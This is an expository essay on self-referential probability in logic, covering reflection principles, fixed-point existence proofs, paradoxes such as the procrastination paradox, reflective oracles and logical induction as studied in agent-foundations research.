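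The first complaint is weaker now that Field and Rosenblatt have shown how to express part of what Kripke's language left out. The second is harder to answer. Suppose the agent believes "Everything I believe is true", which is exactly what a self-trusting agent would like to say. The sentence then applies to itself, so if the agent's other beliefs are all true, it stays in the gap, just as the truth-teller does.

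The four replaced truth values with probabilities. A model, in the logician's sense, is an interpretation of a language that makes each of its sentences true or false. A coherent distribution P is an assignment of numbers to sentences that comes from some probability measure over models: P(A) is the total weight of the models in which A is true. We can also define coherence without mentioning models, by three conditions:

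- If A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1.
- If A and B are logically equivalent, P(A) = P(B).
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why such conditions are enough. (The draft left out the second condition, which several commenters on the walkthrough found they couldn't derive.) We build a theory at random by going through a list of all the sentences. When the theory so far leaves a sentence A open, we add either A or "not A", choosing A with the probability P gives it conditional on the theory so far. The finished theory is consistent, settles every sentence, and contains A with probability exactly P(A). Since every consistent theory has a model, this random process yields a probability measure over models.

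Coherence makes P much more informative than a third truth value. One reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* proposed giving 1 to whatever the axioms prove, 0 to whatever they refute and 0.5 to the rest. Another replied with three statements that the basic axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. The first is that the axiom of choice is false, the second is that it is true and the continuum hypothesis is false, and the third is that both are true. The proposal would give each statement 0.5, for a total of 1.5, but at most one of them can hold, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

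### Why exact self-knowledge fails

To describe its own beliefs, the agent needs a symbol for P in its language. P('A'), with quotation marks, is an expression in that language, while P(A) is the number that the distribution assigns to A. "P is certain of A" means that P(A) = 1. Coherence alone doesn't make the symbol match the function, because a coherent distribution can give A probability 1 and be certain that P('A') has a different value.

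The obvious way to connect them is a two-way principle. For all rational numbers a and b and every sentence A, including those that contain the new symbol:

a < P(A) < b if and only if P(a < P('A') < b) = 1.

No coherent distribution P satisfies this principle. Let G₁ be the diagonal sentence equivalent to "P('G₁') < 1". If P(G₁) < 1, the principle requires P to assign probability 1 to "P('G₁') < 1", which is equivalent to G₁, so P(G₁) = 1. Conversely, if P(G₁) = 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "P('G₁') < 1", so P(G₁) < 1. Therefore P(G₁) < 1 if and only if P(G₁) = 1, which is a contradiction.

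The same sentence also makes an agent's theory inconsistent if the theory contains a certain one-way principle about exact values as an axiom. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the axiom that whatever has probability 1 is certain to have probability 1. Suppose that G₁ has probability 1. By the axiom, it is certain that G₁ has probability 1, so it is certain that G₁ is false, which is impossible. So G₁ doesn't have probability 1, which is what G₁ states. The theory has therefore proved G₁, and since it gives probability 1 to everything it proves, it contradicts itself.

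### Outer reflection and a sentence about 0.3

Christiano and his co-authors kept one direction of the two-way principle, and stated it as a fact about P from outside. This is outer reflection:

If a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P('A') < b) = 1.

For example, let G be the diagonal sentence equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3", or in English, "You give this sentence a probability below 30%."

1. Suppose P(G) < 0.3. Then P is certain that P('G') < 0.3, which is G, so P(G) = 1. Contradiction.
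2. Suppose P(G) > 0.3. Then P is certain that P('G') > 0.3, so P is certain that G is false, and P(G) = 0. Contradiction.
3. So P(G) = 0.3.

By outer reflection, P assigns probability 1 to P('G') being between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within any other positive margin of 0.3. But P can't assign probability 1 to P('G') being exactly 0.3, because it would then assign probability 1 to G being false, and P(G) would be 0 rather than 0.3.

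| Claim about P('G') | Its probability |
|---|---|
| between 0.2999 and 0.3001 | 1 |
| less than 0.3 | 0.3 |
| at least 0.3 | 0.7 |
| exactly 0.3 | at most 0.7 |

The second row follows from the construction of G, since G is the claim that P('G') is less than 0.3. An agent with these beliefs knows its probability for G to within any ordinary positive margin, but is unsure which side of 0.3 it falls on. Any single margin leaves room for this uncertainty. All the margins together are also consistent with it, because the models include numbers that differ from 0.3 by an infinitesimal, an amount smaller than every ordinary positive number.

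Outer reflection also implies a converse, with weak inequalities in place of strict ones. If P assigns positive probability to the claim that P('A') is at least a and at most b, then P(A) is in that range. Otherwise P(A) would be strictly below a or strictly above b, and P would assign probability 1 to that, leaving probability 0 for the original claim.

The difference between strict and weak inequalities also blocks Löb's argument. Maurmann tried the argument on the diagonal sentence E equivalent to "if P('E') > 0 then P('A') = 1". Suppose that P(E) > 0. By outer reflection, P is certain that P('E') > 0, so P gives some positive probability to "P('A') = 1", and by the converse, P(A) = 1. So E is true of P, whatever A is. The next step in Löb's proof would be to conclude E. But E amounts to "P('E') = 0 or P('A') = 1", a claim about exact values, and outer reflection doesn't make P certain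 of those. If P(A) is less than 1, E is true of P, but P gives it probability 0.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. It adds that he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors.

Truth-tellers remain as arbitrary as they were in Kripke's theory. If a sentence is equivalent to the claim that its own probability is above 0.5, the argument used for G rules out every probability except 0, 0.5 and 1, and Maurmann found no way to narrow these down.

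### Why such a distribution exists

The example shows what P would have to do for one sentence, but not that a single P can satisfy outer reflection for all sentences at once. Christiano brought the idea of proving this with a fixed-point theorem to a week-long MIRI workshop. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the group spent most of the week showing that one version after another failed. He presented the finished result at Harvard in October 2013, in the talk *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth*.

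The sentence G illustrates the proof in one dimension. Suppose P gives G probability x, and let Q be a second distribution that is certain of the facts about P, in the sense of outer reflection. If x is below 0.3, then Q(G) = 1. If x is above 0.3, then Q(G) = 0. If x is exactly 0.3, Q is certain only that P('G') is within every positive margin of 0.3, so Q(G) can be anything from 0 to 1. Plotted against x, the possible values of Q(G) form a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at 0.3 and a horizontal line at height 0. For Q and P to be the same distribution, Q(G) must equal x, and the vertical drop contains such a point at height 0.3. If Q were certain of the exact value of P('G'), Q(G) would have to be 0 when x is 0.3, so the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and no such point would exist.

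The full proof does this for all sentences together. It starts with the agent's axioms T, which don't mention P, and adds the symbol P to the language. An assignment of probabilities is then a point in an infinite-dimensional cube, with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each sentence. Let 𝒜 be the set of coherent distributions that assign probability 1 to every axiom in T.

- 𝒜 isn't empty, since we can put all the weight on one model of T.
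- 𝒜 is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two of its members is also a member, because averaging two probability measures gives another.
- 𝒜 is compact. The whole cube is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, and 𝒜 is closed because its defining equations still hold in the limit.

For each P in 𝒜, let f(P) be the set of all Q in 𝒜 that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P('A') < b" about P. This set isn't empty either, because we can take a model of T and interpret the symbol P to match the function P. It is also convex, because if two distributions assign probability 1 to a sentence, so does any weighted average of them.

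The last requirement is that f has a closed graph, which means that if distributions Pₙ converge to P, and distributions Qₙ in f(Pₙ) converge to Q, then Q must be in f(P). Suppose a < P(A) < b. Since the inequalities are strict, a < Pₙ(A) < b also holds for all large enough n. Each of those Qₙ assigns probability 1 to a < P('A') < b, so their limit Q does too. With weak inequalities this would fail, because Pₙ(A) could approach a from below and never enter the range.

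By Kakutani's theorem, a map f from points to sets with these properties has a point P that belongs to f(P). Kakutani proved this for finitely many dimensions, and a commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* pointed out that the paper needed the infinite-dimensional version, due to Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg. A distribution P that belongs to f(P) assigns probability 1 to every such fact about itself, which is outer reflection.

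Because T doesn't mention P, an agent with the axioms of set theory couldn't at first use P to define a set. MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein suggested allowing T to mention P as long as T is consistent with the facts about every coherent distribution, and Christiano agreed that this looked workable.

### The first objections

Commenters on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* began testing the result within days. One suspected that the theorem "might sneakily introduce a meta-language", since the paper hadn't shown that the function P was definable in the original language. The commenter added that the theorem was trivial as stated, because a P that takes only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. The second objection was correct but came from a misprint. The draft had stated outer reflection only for sentences without the symbol P, while its proof covered all sentences. Once the principle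 covers sentences like G, P cannot take only the values 0 and 1.

The point about definability received no direct answer. Outer reflection does compare a symbol in the language with a function outside it, so stating and proving the theorem required a metalanguage, as Kripke's work did. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) later showed how Tarski's theorem can limit the definability of probabilities too. It concerns distributions over models that all interpret arithmetic in the standard way. These distributions give every arithmetical truth probability 1 and every arithmetical falsehood probability 0, so an arithmetical definition of any of them would also define arithmetical truth. That argument doesn't carry over directly to the 2013 distributions, which may assign probabilities between 0 and 1 to arithmetical sentences that T leaves open. The 2013 language still applies one symbol P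 to all its own sentences, with no levels and no gaps.

Abram Demski, now a co-author of *Understanding Trust*, worried that the implication ran only one way. Theories of truth that keep only "if A then Tr('A')" tend to produce gluts, and he asked what stopped P from assigning probability 1 to every claim about its own values. Christiano replied that coherence did, since P can't assign probability 1 both to "P('A') < 0.5" and to "P('A') > 0.5", and that the converse principle supplied most of the missing direction. They agreed that a small glut and a small gap remain. G₁, the sentence equivalent to "P('G₁') < 1", is an example of the glut. Under outer reflection P(G₁) must be 1, so P assigns probability 1 to the false claim that P('G₁') is less than 1. G is an example of the gap, because P('G') is at least 0.3 but P assigns this only probability 0.7.

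Christiano accepted errors of this size and compared them to the rounding errors that make programmers avoid testing whether two decimals are exactly equal. The paper, as quoted in the *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, ends with the stronger claim that Tarski's theorem is "in some sense an artifact of the infinite precision demanded" by complete certainty.

An infinitesimal error can still change a decision. Gary Drescher described an agent that can take a sure 5 or take a gamble that pays 10 if a certain sentence is false and 0 if it is true. The sentence is true exactly when its own probability is below 0.1, so its probability is 0.1 and the gamble is worth 9. But suppose the agent is certain it will take the 5. To evaluate the gamble, it divides the probability that it gambles and the sentence is true by the probability that it gambles. Both are infinitesimal,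 and outer reflection puts no limit on their ratio. The agent can therefore conclude that the sentence would probably be true if it gambled, and take the 5, just as it expected. Rounding errors are also worst when a program divides one tiny number by another, so Christiano's comparison to them supports Drescher's worry as much as Christiano's reassurance. Fallenstein had run into similar problems and thought this use of the theory would need new ideas.

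The last objection was that the proof gives no way to compute P. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* concedes this and says that a self-modifying agent would need a computable version. No coherent distribution that is certain of ordinary arithmetic is computable. If one were, a program could label every sentence "high" or "low", with all theorems of arithmetic high and all refutable sentences low. The liar's construction gives a diagonal sentence equivalent to "the program labels this sentence low". If the program labels it low, arithmetic can prove this by running through the program's steps, so the sentence is a theorem and should be high. If the program labels it high, arithmetic refutes the sentence, so it should be low.

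Even an agent that had such a P would be an odd model of a reasoner with limited time. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues pointed out in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that a coherent distribution that is certain of arithmetic must be certain of the output of every computation that ever finishes, however long it takes. Some algorithms produce probabilities that approach a coherent distribution in the limit, but this alone guarantees little about their values at any finite time. Garrabrant and his colleagues proposed studying those approximations directly.

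## What a reflective agent still cannot believe about itself, 2013 to 2026

An agent that means to rely on its own later conclusions would have to believe something like outer reflection itself, as one general sentence of its own language. That sentence is inner reflection:

For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b, if a < P('A') < b, then P('a < P('A') < b') = 1.

No coherent distribution that satisfies outer reflection can assign probability 1 to both this sentence and the statement that it is itself coherent. Coherence here includes assigning probability 1 to the agent's axioms. The proof again uses G₁, the diagonal sentence equivalent to "P('G₁') < 1". Lines 1 to 4 can be derived in the agent's own language, so P assigns probability 1 to the result.

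1. Suppose P('G₁') < 1.
2. Then P('P('G₁') < 1') = 1. *(inner reflection)*
3. Then P('G₁') = 1, which contradicts line 1. *(construction of G₁, coherence)*
4. So P('G₁') = 1.
5. P is certain of line 4, so it is certain that G₁ is false, and P(G₁) = 0.
6. Then P is certain that P('G₁') < 0.5, although it is also certain of line 4. Contradiction. *(outer reflection)*

This resembles the revenge problem Kripke conceded. His language could not truly state what his construction showed about the liar. Similarly, P cannot assign probability 1 to the principle that protects it from paradox, even though P satisfies that principle.

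P cannot assign even a small positive probability to the sentence "P is coherent and inner reflection holds". Call this sentence R. Lines 1 to 4 show that R implies "not G₁", so P(R) is at most P(not G₁). But outer reflection forces P(G₁) to be 1, so P(not G₁) = 0 and therefore P(R) = 0.

That ended a plan to build up self-trust gradually. Researchers working with Christiano and Fallenstein had hoped to find a logic that gave its own reflection principle positive probability, then strengthen it by repeated conditioning. Conditioning on R means dividing by P(R), which is zero. Conditioning on other evidence E doesn't help, because the new probability of R is P(R and E)/P(E), which is also zero.

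An agent can be certain that "P" is coherent and obeys inner reflection if it gives up outer reflection. Suppose P satisfies outer reflection, and let Q be a second distribution that puts all its weight on a model in which the symbol P stands for that function and the numbers are the ordinary ones. Q is then certain, correctly, that "P" has both properties. But Q differs from P, because Q gives G₁ probability 0 while being certain that P('G₁') is 1. An agent with Q's beliefs would therefore be trusting a distribution other than its own.

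Another option is to weaken inner reflection by a margin ε, so that if a < P('A') < b, then P gives probability above 1 − ε to P('A') lying between a − ε and b + ε. P is certain of every instance of this. If it were not, it would give positive probability to some instance failing, and so to a < P('A') < b. By the converse of outer reflection, P(A) would then lie between a and b inclusive, and two uses of outer reflection would make P certain that the instance holds, a contradiction. But the agent needs to be certain of the general sentence covering every A at once. Christiano reportedly had a proof, using another liar-like sentence, that this is impossible for small enough ε, but the published outline leaves the details to be checked.

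### Numbers larger than every number

P's beliefs about itself also distort its beliefs about arithmetic. The standard model of arithmetic contains only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Non-standard models satisfy the same axioms but also contain numbers larger than all of these. Fallenstein proved that every coherent P satisfying outer reflection gives models with only the standard numbers a total probability of zero.

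1. P(G₁) = 1, so P is certain that P('G₁') < 1.
2. For each ordinary n, P is certain that P('G₁') > 1 − 1/n. *(outer reflection)*
3. Each statement in line 2 fails only on a set of models with weight 0. Countably many such sets together still have weight 0, so all the statements hold at once with weight 1.
4. In the remaining models, P('G₁') falls short of 1 by a positive amount smaller than every 1/n. A standard model contains no such amount.

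P therefore assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('G₁') is below 1 − 1/n for *some* n, but probability 0 to the claim for each particular n. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, counts this as a bad failure of the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the numbers up to n has it. Here the limit is 0, but the probability that some number has the property is 1.

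Line 3 depends on countable additivity, the rule that the weights of countably many non-overlapping sets add up to the weight of their union. Without this rule, the standard models can have all the weight. If P satisfies outer reflection over the theory of everything true in all standard models, we can give the set of standard models in which A is true the weight P(A). The weights still add up correctly for finitely many sets, and outer reflection still holds. But every sentence keeps the probability P gave it, so the gain is smaller than it sounds. The agent's models now contain only ordinary numbers, but the agent is still certain that some number has a certain property, and also certain of each number that it lacks that property.

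### Two decision problems

In Drescher's gamble, an agent certain to take a sure 5 turns down a bet worth 9, because outer reflection doesn't constrain P's beliefs conditional on an action of infinitesimal probability. Fallenstein explained why we can't just require those conditional beliefs to be accurate too. The agent would have to imagine a world in which it takes the worse action while evaluating that action correctly, but an agent that evaluated it correctly would not take it. Adding a rule known as playing chicken, which makes the agent take any action to which it assigns probability exactly 0, makes the imagined world consistent, but that world assigns itself probability 0.

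In the procrastination paradox, infinitely many agents act one after another. Each can press a button, and gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. They all use P and follow a seemingly harmless rule, which is to press the button unless P assigns probability 1 to a later agent pressing it. No infinitesimal probabilities enter the decision. Let Aₙ be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses". The diagonal construction can make "agent n presses" equivalent to "P('Aₙ') < 1".

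1. Suppose P(Aₙ) < 1 for some n.
2. If some agent after n+1 presses, then some agent after n presses. So P(Aₙ₊₁) < 1 as well.
3. Then P is certain that P('Aₙ₊₁') < 1, which means that it is certain that agent n+1 presses. *(outer reflection)*
4. So P is certain of Aₙ, which contradicts line 1.
5. So P(Aₙ) = 1 for every n, and no agent presses.

Every agent is certain that the button will be pressed later, but no agent ever presses it. This belief does not make P inconsistent, because P has non-standard models that include agents whose numbers are larger than every ordinary number.

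Commenters on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* questioned whether the paradox matters. One found it hard to take seriously because so many ways of reasoning fail when the future is infinite. Another pointed out that the chain of trust has no base case, and that the button does get pressed if time is finite or the agents' trust follows an ordering that must end. Discounting the future also helps in this example, since an agent that prefers an early press has a reason to press now. But researchers studying self-modifying agents set out to justify infinite chains of trust, and here every agent in such a chain reaches a false conclusion. The agents we can build that do press the button lack the trust in their successors that made the design attractive.

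### A definable distribution

Christiano asked whether a formula in the agent's existing language, instead of the added symbol, could define P while P remained accurate about whatever that formula defines. This is difficult because the agent's axioms T might prove something about the formula that conflicts with the values P must take.

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, avoids the conflict with a diagonal argument. The formula describes a procedure that first searches for a proof in T that its own outputs will not take some particular finite list of values. If it finds one, it outputs exactly those values. T could then prove that it had done so, which would contradict the first proof. So if T is consistent, no such proof exists, and T cannot rule out any finite pattern of outputs. The procedure goes on to output a coherent distribution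 that satisfies outer reflection.

The distribution is limit-computable: a program can produce a sequence of guesses for each P(A) that converges to the right value, but without indicating when the guesses are close. This is nearly the best possible, since such a distribution can't be computable. The drawback is that T proves almost nothing specific about the distribution, even though the purpose of defining it was to let the agent reason about its own beliefs. One commenter was unworried, and thought an agent could learn about its distribution by conditioning on observations of it, provided the agent didn't start out dogmatically believing falsehoods about itself. The same commenter thought the next step was a distribution that gives positive probability to its own reflection principle, which would require a weaker principle.

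### Ranges and axioms

Philosophers found similar problems in ordinary speech. In one of Campbell-Moore's examples, a candidate named Smith remarks that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today. Unknown to Smith, he will be the next prime minister, so his remark is partly about itself. Like Kripke's example of Nixon and Dean, this case suggests that a language can't exclude the troublesome sentences by their form.

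Campbell-Moore applied Kripke's construction to models with many possible worlds, in which an agent's probabilities are weights on worlds. Some sentences then get only a range. For a paradoxical sentence, the construction may settle only that its probability is at least 0 and at most 1. She also restated the principle that an agent knows its own probabilities, by adding a truth predicate:

If "the probability of A is at least r" is true, then that statement has probability 1.

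If the construction gives the sentence "The probability of this sentence is less than 1/2" only the range from 0 to 1, then "its probability is at least 1/2" isn't true, so the principle imposes no constraint. This version is consistent, and the semantics can satisfy a suitable form of the Gaifman condition, which the 2013 distribution could not. But an agent offered a bet on such a sentence usually needs either a single probability or a further rule for choosing with ranges. The final interpretation also closes off the truth predicate, as Kripke had considered doing, with the same drawback.

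In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) instead kept exact probabilities and asked what an agent can assert about them in its theory. Their basic system has the usual laws of finite probability and a rule that anything the theory proves has probability 1. It allows an agent little knowledge of its own probabilities. Adding the principle that whatever has probability 1 is certain to have probability 1 makes the theory inconsistent. They showed that one also can't add "if A has probability below 1, then it is certain that A has probability below 1", or its converse.

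The theory can't even prove the general statement that whatever it proves has probability 1. Suppose a consistent extension S of the theory proves "Whatever S proves has probability 1", and let H be the diagonal sentence equivalent to "S proves H, but H does not have probability 1".

1. S refutes H, because H contradicts the principle.
2. So S proves that H has probability 0. *(the rule for proved sentences)*
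3. If S proved H, H would have probability 1. So S proves that it does not prove H. *(the principle, line 2)*
4. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so S has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is inconsistent.

The theory can consistently include the claim that whatever is certain to be certain is certain. Cieśliński and colleagues also note that a probability function might satisfy the forbidden principle about probability 1 as long as the theory doesn't have it as an axiom, because every axiom automatically gets probability 1. Outer and inner reflection differ in the same way.

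Adding an infinite form of additivity, close to the Gaifman condition, gives a theory that is consistent but ω-inconsistent. For some property, the theory proves of each number that it lacks the property, but also proves that some number has it. The theory therefore has no standard model, although everything it proves in ordinary mathematics is true. "Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability" recommends the version with only finite additivity as the background for studying other principles.

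### Oracles that answer at random

A different approach replaces sentences with programs. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) considered programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle, an idealized device that answers questions no program could answer alone. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program, which may consult the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

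The liar becomes a program that queries an oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability x, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer yes, so x would be 1 and 1 − x would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer no, so 1 − x would be 1, again a contradiction. So x must be 0.5, which means the oracle answers at random. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all programs that are certain to finish with output 0 or 1.

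The randomness is useful in games. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each player could predict the other exactly, no pair of definite choices would be stable. Players who consult a reflective oracle about each other reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, this means each player chooses heads half the time. For every equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it.

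An agent with an oracle can therefore reason about agents as powerful as itself. However, the oracle only answers questions about what programs output, not about arbitrary sentences of arithmetic. The agent can also still procrastinate, because the oracle can consistently report that some agent will press the button even if none ever does.

Recent work has extended what such agents can learn. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class their opponents use. Earlier classes that contained such best responses were small. The construction also yields an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future choices. However, all the players consult the same limit-computable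 oracle, which is a strong assumption for agents built separately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead uses an oracle that answers questions about one particular predictor, and proves that a predictor can consistently use an oracle about itself.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that this kind of self-reference can help prediction. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method for predicting a sequence of bits that averages over computable hypotheses and gives simpler ones more weight. Suppose every even bit repeats the one before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. The ordinary method can fail to learn this rule, because an adversary can use the method's own predictions to choose the odd bits. In the reflective version, hypotheses can use the predictor's forecasts, so one hypothesis can apply the rule to even bits and copy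 the predictor's forecasts for odd ones. This hypothesis does no worse than the predictor on odd bits, so if the predictor kept making mistakes on even bits, it would fall further and further behind the hypothesis. Because the predictor's forecasts average over all its hypotheses, it can't fall behind any of them without limit, so it must learn the rule.

### Beliefs that improve every day

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, drops the assumption that an agent ever finishes forming its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a logical inductor as setting a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence every day, while a slow process proves more theorems. The price is the sentence's current probability, and a share in the sentence pays 1 if it is true. The defining requirement is that no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks a bounded amount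 can make unlimited profits.

Let Gₙ be the diagonal sentence equivalent to "The price of Gₙ on day n is below 0.3". If the price were below 0.29 on infinitely many days, Gₙ would be true on each of them, so a trader could buy shares that would eventually pay 1 and make unlimited profits. If the price were above 0.31 on infinitely many days, Gₙ would be false on each of them, and the trader could sell instead. The same argument works for any fixed margin, so the price of Gₙ on day n approaches 0.3 as n grows. This resembles P's treatment of G, but the inductor is a program that one could in principle run, and its errors are ordinary numbers that shrink with time.

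The guarantee is weak for any particular day. The definition allows a trader to make a finite profit, so it permits any finite number of bad prices and sets no deadline for them to stop. Kusum's reflective predictor has a stronger guarantee in one respect. If an average of its errors, weighted by a computable function of its forecasts, includes enough predictions, that average always converges to zero. The corresponding general result for logical inductors shows only that the average error repeatedly returns near zero, though it also converges if they get suitable feedback. Kusum's predictor has an advantage in this comparison because it sees each bit before forecasting the next, while a logical inductor may wait a very long time for a proof.

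The argument about Gₙ works because a computation eventually gives the price on day n. It doesn't extend to the diagonal sentence equivalent to "The price of this sentence converges to a number below 0.3". If the theory proved this sentence, the price would go to 1 and the sentence would be false. If the theory refuted it, the price would go to 0 and the sentence would be true. A theory that proves only truths therefore neither proves nor refutes it, so no share ever pays out and the trading argument can't force its price toward 0.3.
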